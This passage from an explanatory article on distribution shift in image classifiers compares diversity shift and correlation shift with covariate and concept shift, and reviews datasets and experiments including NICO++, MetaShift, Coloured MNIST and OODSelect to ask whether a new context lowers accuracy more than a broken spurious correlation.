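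Step 1 includes the label so that correlation shift can be detected. If grass is equally common in both sets, the ground alone doesn't help the network tell which set an image came from. But in the example above, a camel on grass is five times as likely to come from the test set, so the network does better if its eight numbers include information about the ground. Core features should add little to either estimate, because they occur in both sets with the same relation to the label.

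Ye and colleagues checked the estimator on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. They fixed the relation between colour and class at a setting of 0.1 in training and varied it at test. The second column shows the exact values given by the definition, assuming the setting is the share of one class that has a given colour, with the shares swapped for the other class. The last column shows the earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are.

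| Test setting | Correlation shift, exact | Correlation shift, estimated | Diversity shift, estimated | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.1, digits turned blue | 0 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The estimator passes this test because it puts the shifts in the right order and attributes them to the right cause, though it underestimates correlation shift by 10–20%. The earth mover's distance hardly changes as the correlation shift disappears.

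On real datasets, the estimates mostly fall close to one axis or the other.

| Dataset | What differs between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue slides | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | Relation of hair colour to gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
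| NICO | Relation of settings to animals and vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected to match ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The estimates mostly sort the datasets sensibly, but their sizes are much less reliable. Camelyon17's estimate is above the theoretical maximum of 1, with an error of ±0.80, and one of the larger networks that Ye and colleagues tried on PACS produced an estimate of 2.68. The ImageNet-R result is also odd, because paintings and cartoons count almost entirely as diversity shift in PACS but hardly at all in ImageNet-R.

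Ye and colleagues think the correlation shift of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2 helps to explain why networks do worse on it, even though its photographs look just like the originals. That may be right, but the estimator has to fit a separate density for each class, and ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per class. Errors in those densities could look like correlation shift.

### Why NICO counts as correlation shift

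NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in contexts such as "on snow" or "in water", can be split to test either new contexts or a reversed correlation. Ye and colleagues used only four contexts that animals and vehicles share, and split the photographs so that the correlation between context and class reverses between training and test. Their two training sets together have 30 animals and 790 vehicles on snow, while the test set has 90 animals and 10 vehicles on snow. Vehicles also outnumber animals on beaches in training and animals outnumber vehicles there in the test set, while the reverse is true for forests and grass. All four contexts occur in training, so this split tests a shift in the correlation and not new contexts.

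These counts can also be used to check the estimator. Applying the definition directly to the four contexts gives a correlation shift of about 0.86, but the estimate was 0.24. For CelebA, the counts by gender and hair colour give about 0.44, and the estimate was 0.29. The estimator seems to miss much more of the shift in photographs than in coloured digits, probably because a beach is harder for a network to recognise than the colour red. The estimates are therefore good enough to identify which kind of shift dominates a dataset, but not to conclude that one dataset has twice as much shift as another.

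The original NICO was awkward for testing new contexts because its contexts differed from one category to the next. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) fixed this in *NICO++*, a much larger collection whose 80 categories all share 10 contexts, including grass, water, dim light and winter. Researchers can therefore withhold "water" from every category in training and then test on it. Each category also has 10 contexts of its own, which can be an action, a camera angle or an accompanying object. The team searched the web with more than 32,000 combinations of category and context, downloaded over a million images and kept the 232,400 that two annotators agreed on.

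The collection can also mix the two shifts. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues drew training and test contexts separately for each category, so a context could go with one category in training and another at test. In a second setting, they prevented this for the contexts that dominate training. ERM scored 74.2% in the first setting and 78.0% in the second. The test contexts also differed between the settings, so the gap is only weak evidence that the changed pairings lowered the score.

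### Covariate shift and concept shift

Zhang and colleagues also measure two kinds of shift but divide them differently. Covariate shift is again a change in which images occur, while concept shift is a change in the label a given image receives.

To measure covariate shift, they look for the two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and test:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1, h_2} \left| L_{\text{tr}}(h_1, h_2) - L_{\text{te}}(h_1, h_2) \right|.$$

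$L_{\text{tr}}(h_1, h_2)$ is the average disagreement between $h_1$ and $h_2$ on training images, and $L_{\text{te}}(h_1, h_2)$ is the same average on test images. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be any functions, and disagreement means giving different labels, the largest possible gap between the two averages is $\frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of training and test images. Concept shift can be measured by how often the training labelling rule $f_{\text{tr}}$ disagrees with the test labelling rule $f_{\text{te}}$. This gives one figure on training images and another on test images, and both are reported, as the smaller and the larger.

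This division is based on the whole image, so it doesn't match the one between diversity and correlation shift. Breaking the correlation between camels and sand changes how common some images are but doesn't change any image's label, as with the outdoor cats. The table applies both schemes to the cows and camels, with each image reduced to an animal and the ground under it.

| Test set | Diversity | Correlation | Covariate | Concept |
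|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and sand only, correlation gone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half on snow, correlation intact on grass and sand | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half on snow, correlation gone | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0 |

Every row has covariate shift but no concept shift, because the labelling rule never changes under the causal graph that Ye and colleagues assume. Zhang and colleagues' scheme therefore can't distinguish a broken correlation from a new context.

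Yet Zhang and colleagues' estimates of concept shift on real datasets are far from zero. The two figures are 0.15 and 0.19 for NICO++, and 0.43 and 0.54 for PACS. Estimated covariate shift is about the same for both datasets, at 0.34 for NICO++ and 0.33 for PACS. They prove that the loss on the test set must be at least the larger concept shift figure minus both the covariate shift and the training loss. They conclude that no method can remove all of the drop in performance on PACS, while methods could still approach the best possible result on NICO++.

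That conclusion about PACS is doubtful. A sketch of a dog is labelled "dog" whether it is in the training set or the test set, so the true labelling rules for the two sets hardly differ. Nobody can observe those rules directly, so Zhang and colleagues used networks in their place, training one on each set and testing it on the other. If a network trained on photographs fails on sketches, their estimate counts that failure as a change in the concept, so it largely measures the failure to generalise that it is supposed to explain.

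Chen and Xia (2026) identify the mathematical problem behind this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. As with the ship's deck, the training data leave the label's probability undefined for inputs that never occur in training, so an average over such inputs has no definite value. Definitions that compare labelling rules input by input therefore fail when a new context contains such inputs.

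An alternative is to match training examples with similar test examples using optimal transport, which minimises the average distance between matched examples. That distance measures covariate shift, and the average difference in label between matched examples measures concept shift. The two can be combined with the training error to give an upper bound on the test error. On Coloured MNIST, the estimated bound followed the actual error closely. On PACS, it was much looser, though it rose and fell with the error in each run.

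This makes concept shift well defined, but the measured shift now depends on which images count as similar. If a cow on sand is matched with a training image of a cow on snow, the measure shows no concept shift. If the representation gives the ground more weight than the animal, the cow on sand will usually be matched with a camel, because camels make up 90% of the training images on sand. The measure will then show a concept shift that isn't there.

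### The names in use

Other papers use many different names for these shifts. Wiles and colleagues, working at the same time as Ye and colleagues, separated "spurious correlation", "low-data drift" and "unseen data shift". The measures of diversity and correlation shift can miss low-data drift, in which some attributes are rare in training. SubpopBench, a later benchmark, uses "attribute generalisation" for attributes that are missing from training. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) contrasts "marginal" and "conditional" shift. It varies marginal shift by changing the proportions of hair or digit colours, and conditional shift by changing how strongly those colours correlate with the label.

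The word "contextual" is a particularly unreliable guide to which kind of shift a paper is about. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) uses "contextual bias" to mean reliance on correlated cues, including gender in celebrity photographs, so the term there refers to spurious correlations that can break, not to a change in the whole context.

| Name | Who uses it | Nearest equivalent |
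|---|---|---|
| Unseen data shift | Wiles and colleagues | Diversity shift |
| Attribute generalisation | SubpopBench | Diversity shift |
| Marginal shift | *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* | A change in proportions, and diversity shift if a value is absent from one side |
| Conditional shift | The same paper | Correlation shift |
| Domain shift | Dimitriadis and colleagues | Either one |
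| Contextual shift | No standard definition | Usually diversity shift, if the contexts are new |

Labels based on what changes in the image are no more precise. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 29 datasets by type of shift and puts both NICO++ and Waterbirds under "background". The test backgrounds in NICO++ are new, while those in Waterbirds are the same land and water as in training, paired differently with the birds.

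### Two definitions of "out of context"

The measures above describe whole datasets. Madras and Zemel instead picked out individual photographs, using their two definitions of context, one based on the other objects present and one on the overall scene. They called the result NOOCH (Naturally-Occurring Out-of-context Challenge sets). It uses everyday photographs from COCO, a large collection in which the objects are outlined and each image has five captions. Each task is to decide whether a particular object is present.

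Under the first definition, the companion object must also be easier to spot than the target, so size matters. For a target $Y$ and another object $C$, they calculate

$$A(C, Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ is present}],$$

where area is the share of the image that an object covers. If $A$ exceeds 0.05, $C$ counts as a context cue. Grass is a cue for cows and a dining table is a cue for bowls. A photograph is a "hard positive" if the target is there but its cues are missing or very small, and a "hard negative" if a cue is prominent but the target is absent.

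Madras and Zemel call their second definition gist. They use a language model to turn an image's captions into a list of numbers, which they compare with the average for training images that contain the target. A hard positive contains the target but has captions that are unusual for such images, and a hard negative lacks the target but has captions that are typical of them. Madras and Zemel set the cut-off so that both definitions selected the same number of images.

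Two photographs containing cows show how the definitions differ. One shows cows on pavement. It meets the first definition because there is no grass, but not the second, because cows are still the main subject. The other shows a giraffe in a grassy field with some white cows behind it, and meets only the second definition. GroupDRO had a much lower loss than ERM on the pavement photograph (0.7 against 5.2) but a higher loss on the giraffe photograph (1.4 against 0.3).

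Madras and Zemel then chose the 12 objects for which ERM's loss rose most on the hard examples from the first definition. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random image with the object above a random image without it.

| Hard examples selected by | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading objects | 0.865 | 0.911 |
| Unusual or misleading gist | 0.826 | 0.849 |

Gist was harder for both methods, even though the choice of objects should have made the first definition harder. GroupDRO's advantage over ERM was also half as large with gist. GroupDRO's groups came from the object labels, so they described the first kind of context better than they described gist.

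Madras and Zemel see this as a sign that networks find more holistic shifts harder. But captions tend to leave out small background objects, like the cows behind the giraffe, so some of the extra difficulty may come from the size of the object rather than the strangeness of the scene. Both definitions also select unusual photographs from the same collection as the training images, so neither fully tests contexts that are absent from training.

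### Size and difficulty

Ye and colleagues warn that their measures of shift indicate which training methods are more likely to help, not how difficult a dataset is. For example, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita both have estimated diversity shifts of around 1, but ERM scored 94.7% on the first and 42.6% on the second. Much of that gap is unrelated to the shift, since Camelyon17 has two classes and Terra Incognita has ten. An experiment to find out which kind of shift lowers accuracy more has to keep the task the same and change only the shift.

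## Does accuracy fall further when the whole context changes?

Two studies have compared the two shifts directly, with opposite results. On MetaShift's cat and dog images, Liang and Zou found lower accuracy in distant new contexts than under a broken correlation. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models and found the broken correlation harder. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team built its tests.

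### How MetaShift measures distance between contexts

For every class in Visual Genome, such as "dog", Liang and Zou made one group of photographs for each annotated object or setting that appeared with it: dogs with shelves, dogs with boats, dogs in sunny weather. After dropping the smallest groups, they had 12,868 of them across 410 classes. A photograph can belong to several groups, so the overlap between two groups $X$ and $Y$ gives a first measure of how similar the contexts are:

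$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}.$$

If 40 photographs show a cat with a sink, 50 show a cat with a tap, and 30 of these show both, the overlap is $30/40 = 0.75$.

Overlap alone can't rank contexts that never share a photograph. Shelves and desks might have no dog photographs in common, and neither might shelves and surfboards, but shelves and desks are clearly more alike. Liang and Zou therefore linked the groups into a network, ignoring very small overlaps, and gave each group $i$ a position $x_i$ by minimising

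$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between groups $i$ and $j$. Strongly linked groups end up close together, and so do groups that have many neighbours in common. The positions must also average to zero and have a fixed spread, or the solution would put every group at the same point. The distance $d$ between two contexts is the straight-line distance between their positions.

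For each of four tasks, Liang and Zou fixed the test photographs and one class's training photographs, and chose training contexts for the other class that were increasingly far from the test context. The table gives ERM's accuracy in per cent, with $d$ in brackets.

| Task | Test photographs | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 129 dogs with shelves | 84.4 (0.44) | 60.5 (0.71) | 35.7 (1.12) | 24.0 (1.43) |
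| Bus or truck | 161 trucks with aeroplanes | 95.0 (0.81) | 86.3 (1.20) | 70.2 (1.42) | 60.9 (1.52) |
| Elephant or horse | 140 horses with barns | 96.4 (0.44) | 82.1 (0.63) | 79.3 (0.89) | 72.9 (1.44) |
| Bowl or cup | 375 cups with coffee | 88.8 (0.16) | 76.8 (0.47) | 40.1 (1.03) | 27.6 (1.31) |

In every row, accuracy falls as the distance $d$ increases. But values of $d$ are not comparable across classes, because each class has its own network of contexts. At a distance of about 1.4, ERM classified 70.2% of the trucks and 24.0% of the dogs correctly.

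### What the cat and dog figures compare

ERM's worst-group accuracy was 56.2% when only 1% of the training photographs broke the correlation between animal and location. The 24.0% accuracy in the farthest context looks much worse. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about 7 points either way for the 24.0% (129 test photographs) and about 8 for the 56.2% (about 144 photographs).

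Both tests probably involve the same shortcut, which is to predict "cat" from an indoor setting. The shelf test therefore resembles one group in the correlation test, the indoor dogs, so the worst-group accuracy is the right figure to compare it with.

The training sets also differed. The shelf experiment used 400 photographs, compared with 1,700 in the correlation experiment. In its most distant training set, the dogs were photographed with boats and surfboards, and probably few or none were indoors. The shelf experiment was therefore close to a rerun of the correlation experiment with about a quarter of the data and none of the exceptions. Accuracy could have dropped well below 56.2% even if shelves had appeared in the training photographs.

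The other tasks fit this explanation fairly well. Accuracy fell below one half in only two of the four tasks. In both, the training contexts of the two classes overlapped in the nearest condition but not in the farthest. In the nearest condition, dogs and cats both appeared with beds, and cups and bowls both appeared with trays. In the farthest, cups appeared with toilets and boxes, while bowls appeared with fruit and trays, so a table with food on it suggested a bowl. The test cups came with coffee and were probably often on such tables. For buses and trucks, both classes still appeared with traffic lights in the farthest condition, and accuracy stayed above one half. Moving the training context away from the test context therefore also changed how well context predicted the label. $d$ measures only the distance between the training and test contexts, because it does not depend on the other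 class.

Liang and Zou repeated both experiments with ten animals instead of two. ERM scored 26.5% in the farthest context and 33.9% on the worst group with 1% exceptions, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 7. When they rebuilt the two-animal correlation experiment with 3,000 training images made from COCO photographs, worst-group accuracy with 1% exceptions was 45.2%. The large gap in the original experiments is therefore not a stable result.

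A new context can do almost no harm to accuracy. Liang and Zou trained a network on cats and dogs in about two dozen contexts, with 50 photographs from each, and left out cats with taps and dogs with frisbees. The network classified 98.1% of those cats and 96.6% of those dogs correctly. These figures are not typical, because Liang and Zou picked the two contexts they suspected were easy. A network that relied on whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors would also have done well, since a cat by a tap is usually indoors and a dog with a frisbee is usually outdoors.

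### Five training methods on both tests

Liang and Zou also trained networks with GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL and CDANN instead of ERM. The last three add penalties intended to make the network use features that behave alike in every training domain. The table gives percentage accuracy on cats and dogs.

| Method | New context, $d = 0.44$ | New context, $d = 1.12$ | New context, $d = 1.43$ | Worst group, 12% exceptions | Worst group, 1% exceptions |
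|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4 | 35.7 | 24.0 | 71.5 | 56.2 |
| IRM | 81.4 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 72.9 | 52.8 |
| GroupDRO | 83.7 | 43.4 | 26.4 | 70.1 | 57.6 |
| CORAL | 79.8 | 48.1 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| CDANN | 72.9 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 75.0 | 62.5 |

ERM came first in all four tasks at the smallest distance, though its lead over GroupDRO on cats and dogs was only one photograph out of 129. At the largest distance, IRM came first in two tasks, GroupDRO in one and CDANN in one. When the spurious correlation broke, CDANN had the best worst-group accuracy with 12% and with 1% exceptions, but IRM and GroupDRO tied for first at 6%.

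These rankings are weak evidence about which method is best, because Liang and Zou used the default settings from DomainBed, a widely used software library for comparing such methods, and did not tune them for each task. DomainBed's version of ERM also shows the network examples from small domains more often than their share of the data, so the baseline already corrects for some of the imbalance. All the networks had trained on ImageNet first. The choice of method mattered much less than the choice of training data. On cats and dogs, going from the nearest context to the farthest lowered every method's accuracy by at least 40 points, while the best and worst methods in the farthest context were 10 points apart.

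### Building both shifts from the same attribute

MetaShift's contexts are realistic, but its experiments change several things at once. The alternative is to start from images with known attributes and choose which combinations go into the training set. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, did this with 19 methods and more than 85,000 models on six image datasets. They write the frequency of a label $y$ in terms of one other attribute $a$:

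$$p(y) = \sum_a p(y \mid a)\, p(a).$$

A spurious correlation changes $p(y \mid a)$. Changing $p(a)$ instead produces either "low-data drift", where some values of $a$ are rare in training, or "unseen data shift", where some are missing. In the test set, every combination of attributes is equally common.

For Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumour tissue, the attribute is the hospital. To create a spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues took nearly all their tumour images from some hospitals and nearly all their normal images from the others. To create unseen data shift, they kept some hospitals out of training.

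This design could have shown which shift lowers accuracy more, but that wasn't the study's main question. Its headline results give each method's gain over a baseline network, or its place among the 19, and none of its seven takeaways ranks the shifts by difficulty. The two shifts also don't always involve the same attribute. On photographs of toys, the correlation involved lighting, while the unseen values were camera angles.

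On dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, Wiles and colleagues usually trained networks to predict shape and kept one colour out of training. In an appendix experiment, they trained networks to predict colour instead and kept some shapes out, and all the methods scored close to 100%. Colour is so easy to recognise that the unfamiliar shapes did little harm. How much a new value lowers accuracy therefore depends on how the network recognises the core feature, and a ranking of shifts by difficulty for one label may not hold for another.

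### Is a spurious correlation the hardest shift?

Jeon and colleagues extended this approach to shifts that occur together, such as a spurious correlation in object colour combined with an unseen background colour. They tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Averaged over the algorithms, spurious correlation lowered accuracy most, followed by unseen data shift and then low-data drift. Spurious correlation alone also lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts combined. When a spurious correlation was already present, adding other shifts hardly lowered accuracy further.

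This is the best evidence against the claim that context shift is worse, but the design favours that outcome. To compare shifts fairly, Jeon and colleagues needed training sets of equal size, and mainly had these for dSprites and for CelebA, the celebrity photographs. In dSprites there are three shapes and three colours, and all nine combinations are equally common in the test set. A network that has learned to answer entirely by colour gets three of the nine right, or 33%. Now suppose that one colour was missing from training and the network handles the other two perfectly. If it guesses on the new colour, it scores

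$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 78\%.$$

Even if it got every image in the new colour wrong, it would score 67%.

In CelebA, the task is to tell men from women, and hair is either black or another colour. A network that relies completely on hair colour scores 50%, while one that guesses whenever the hair colour is new scores 75%. In both datasets, unseen data shift affects only part of the test set, so it can't easily lower accuracy as much as a complete shortcut can. Reporting accuracy separately for the images with new values would remove this limit.

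The correlations were also close to perfect, with only 1% of training examples breaking them. CelebA's training set had 227 photographs, so the network had about two exceptions to learn from. A weaker correlation would probably have lowered accuracy much less. With MetaShift's cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy was 15 points higher with 12% exceptions than with 1%. Adding further shifts to a spurious correlation made little difference, but that may be only because the network was already following the shortcut most of the time, so accuracy had little further to fall.

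None of these tests changes the whole context. Jeon and colleagues withheld values of single attributes, such as a hair colour or the presence of a smile, and kept the rest of the image within its usual range. Their result applies to diversity shift in one feature, and generalising to a new place with different light and objects could be much harder.

A broken correlation can push accuracy below the level of guessing because it gives the network evidence for the wrong answer, while an unfamiliar value mostly just removes evidence. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* shows this with networks that predict gender from photographs. When every training face had black hair and every test face had grey hair, the network became less sure of its prediction. When the relation between hair colour and gender reversed, its prediction reversed too.

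### Lighting, materials and viewpoint

Measuring the effect of a new context without a shortcut requires images in which the changed feature never predicted the label. *What makes domain generalization hard?* (Madan, 2022) came close with SemanticDG, a set of computer-generated rooms based on 3D scans of real ones. The rooms come in 15 domains, of which five differ in lighting, five in surface materials and five in camera viewpoint. Each material domain has 50 materials that no other domain uses, assigned to objects at random, so a material gives almost no information about what an object is.

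In *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (2022), a revised version of the same work, Madan, Li and colleagues held out one domain of each kind for testing. They trained a ResNet-18 on one to four of the remaining domains, keeping the total number of images constant. They also ran the experiment on photographs, using colour correction and style transfer to imitate changes of lighting and material. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the held-out domain.

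| What is new at test | Rendered rooms, 1 training domain | Rendered rooms, 4 training domains | Photographs, 1 training domain | Photographs, 4 training domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85 | 94 | 93 | 100 |
| Materials | 64 | 89 | 36 | 96 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 73 | 46 | 75 |

Accuracy fell a lot on new materials when the network had trained on only one set of them. Training on four sets, with the same number of images, raised accuracy by 25 points in the rendered rooms and by 60 in the photographs. The rendered materials were assigned at random, so a broken link between material and label can't explain much of the loss in the rendered rooms. Limited variety in training was enough to cause it. Variety helped less with viewpoint, where at least a quarter of the answers were still wrong after training on four domains.

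People did equally well on all three kinds of change in Madan's experiments, so the differences between the rows seem to come from how networks recognise objects rather than from how hard the images are. The order of the rows is less certain, because a separate ERM baseline in the revised paper, also trained on four domains of rendered rooms, scored 83% on new lighting, 75% on new materials and 79% on new viewpoints.

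Materials and viewpoints are also not purely context, because a chair itself looks different in a new fabric or from above. Of the three, lighting is the closest to a change in the surroundings, and changing it reduced accuracy the least. In contrast, changing the colour cast of Nagarajan and colleagues' tinted cats and dogs lowered accuracy by 20 points or more, because it broke an invisible correlation.

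Using the surroundings even improved accuracy. Madan and colleagues built a network with one branch for the object and another for the whole scene, and trained it on four domains. It scored 98% on new lighting, 94% on new materials and 83% on new viewpoints, ahead of every method they tried that used only the object. The rooms kept their layout and furniture throughout, so a desk was still a good clue for identifying a chair. The network would lose that clue in a place where the objects usually found near a chair were missing.

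### Objects in unlikely scenes

Classifiers have to choose a label, but an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it, can also fail by reporting nothing. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five modern detectors by cutting objects out of COCO photographs and placing them on other backgrounds. They scored how well an object $o$ suits a scene $c$ by normalised pointwise mutual information:

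$$\text{NPMI}(o, c) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(o, c)}{p(o)\,p(c)}}{-\ln p(o, c)}.$$

It is $-1$ if the two never occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always do.

With new natural backgrounds, the detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects, depending on the detector, but made 33% to 61% fewer false detections. They mostly overlooked objects rather than confusing them with something else. Average precision, the standard summary score, fell only to between 78% and 93% of its original level, so it gave little indication of how many more objects the detectors missed.

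Detectors did best on pairings in the middle of the scale, not on those where the scene best suited the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues counted how often a detector proposed any box that roughly fitted the object, however low its confidence. In the fifth of pairings with the lowest NPMI, this happened 22.5% less often than in the original photographs. The loss was 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the highest. Cutting and pasting affects every pairing, so the small loss in the middle fifth suggests that editing artefacts explain little of the larger losses elsewhere. Detectors may do worse in the highest fifth because they rely on an object having its usual size, position and lighting in a familiar scene, which a pasted object often lacks. Bersch and colleagues found that classifiers' accuracy fell more steadily with distance, but they measured distance differently.

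The pattern was similar in unedited photographs. Compared with the middle pairings, average precision across 36,335 objects was 23–35% lower for the least compatible pairings and 6–14% lower for the most compatible. These photographs also differ in other ways, such as object size, so they are better evidence for the pattern than for the exact numbers.

Detectors, including the most recent ones, clearly depend on context. But a low score here usually means a familiar object in a familiar type of scene where it seldom occurs, which is closer to a broken correlation than to a context absent from training. Zlotnikov and colleagues also tried backgrounds with no scene, which increased missed objects by an average of only 13% for a plain colour and 32% for blurry noise. These figures come from a different selection of images, so they aren't strictly comparable with those for natural backgrounds,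 but they suggest that a missing context is less of a problem than a misleading or cluttered one.

### Accuracy on the line

Evidence from large benchmarks seemed to show that broken shortcuts were a minor problem in practice. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on their original test data and on shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new conditions. Models that did better on the original data almost always did better on the shifted data. The relation is close to a straight line after a transformation:

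$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}),$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ are a model's accuracies on the original and shifted data, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.

If shortcuts caused most failures, we might expect the models that do best on the original data to do worst on the shifted data. A model that relies more on a shortcut gains accuracy where the shortcut holds and loses it where the shortcut breaks, so the ranking would reverse if models differed mainly in how much they rely on shortcuts. Many researchers therefore took the upward line as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

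The line describes how models rank, though, not how far their accuracy drops. With $a = 2$, a model that scores 97.7% on the original data scores 84% on the shifted data, and one that starts at 84% falls to 69%. The better model stays ahead, but both lose about 14 points. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relations in some cases, including Camelyon17.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that the upward line can conceal large groups of images for which the relation reverses. Their method, OODSelect, finds these groups as follows:

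1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. Record each model's accuracy on the original distribution and which of the shifted examples it gets right.
2. Give each shifted example a weight between 0 and 1, written together as $s$, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}(A_{\text{in}}, A_{\text{out}}^{s}) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert s \rVert_1)^2.$$

3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the examples.

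Here $A_{\text{out}}^{s}$ is accuracy on the selected examples, and both accuracies are transformed as above. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to a target $S$. The table shows the largest selections that still gave a clearly negative correlation, about $-0.3$ or below.

| Dataset | What is new at test | Test examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
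| CivilComments (online comments) | Demographic groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (photographs) | Source collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but $-0.60$ on the 55,000 selected images. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on these images, but their gains on the other 23% were large enough to hide this. For the wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 on all the images and $-0.77$ on a selection of up to 1,000. Bobcats in the selection were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out included some in the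 centre of the frame in daylight.

A search through thousands of examples will usually find some pattern by chance, so the controls matter. Randomly selected images still showed the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so Salaudeen and colleagues had not simply collected hard or mislabelled images. The result also held when they selected images with one family of architectures and checked them with another, though its strength changed.

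It is less certain that shortcuts are the cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative. In most of the datasets, nobody has identified which feature misleads the better models. OODSelect can also miss a shortcut if every model relies on it to the same degree, because the shortcut then can't explain differences between models and no negative correlation appears. The share of selected images is therefore a poor estimate of how many failures come from shortcuts. In the conference version of their paper, Salaudeen and colleagues make the safer claim that the upward line "can be" an artefact of aggregation.

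Even so, the result matters for comparing the two shifts. Ye and colleagues estimate that Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have almost pure diversity shift, and researchers use both to test generalisation to new places. If better models do worse on a quarter or more of the images, familiar cues that have become misleading probably cause part of the failure in these new contexts. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the images that looked least like the training set, according to CLIP's representations. This often gave positive correlations, including 0.52 for the ten most distant images in PACS, so the images that look newest are not, in general, the ones on which better models do worse.

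### Is context shift worse?

Accuracy does not always fall further when the whole context changes, and MetaShift's results support either answer depending on which settings are compared. ERM scored 84.4% in a new context at distance $d = 0.44$ from the training dogs, but 71.5% on its worst group when the training data had 12% exceptions to the correlation, so the broken correlation reduced accuracy more. At $d = 1.43$ and with 1% exceptions, the scores were 24.0% and 56.2% respectively, and the new context reduced accuracy more. Nobody has established what distance between contexts is equivalent to a given percentage of exceptions, so we can't say which comparison is fairer.

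There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that an unfamiliar setting can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no correlation to break. The strongest evidence comes from the random materials in Madan and colleagues' rooms. But those materials covered the objects as well as the rooms, and new lighting, which did not change the objects' surfaces, reduced accuracy much less. There is little evidence that new surroundings alone reduce accuracy as much.

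A better experiment would train a network on a fixed number of photographs, with a known share of exceptions to the correlation. It would then test the network in both familiar and new contexts, with some animals where the training correlation would predict them and some where it wouldn't. If novelty itself is harmful, accuracy should fall in new contexts even where the correlation still holds. The closest test in MetaShift used cats with taps and dogs with frisbees. The network got more than 96% right, but Liang and Zou had chosen those contexts because they looked easy.

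## Why might a new context be harder than a broken shortcut?

Researchers have offered four explanations. First, a network gets no training signal about feature values that are missing from its training data. Second, many features change together, so nobody can label, balance or remove them one at a time. Third, networks mix irrelevant features into useful ones. Fourth, context is partly informative, so a network loses useful information when it can't use the context. These explanations predict different kinds of failure, which a small example makes easier to compare.

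### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier adds up evidence into a score and is correct whenever the score is positive. The core feature adds 2, and noise adds a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution. With nothing else in the score, the error rate is $\Phi(-2) \approx 2\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

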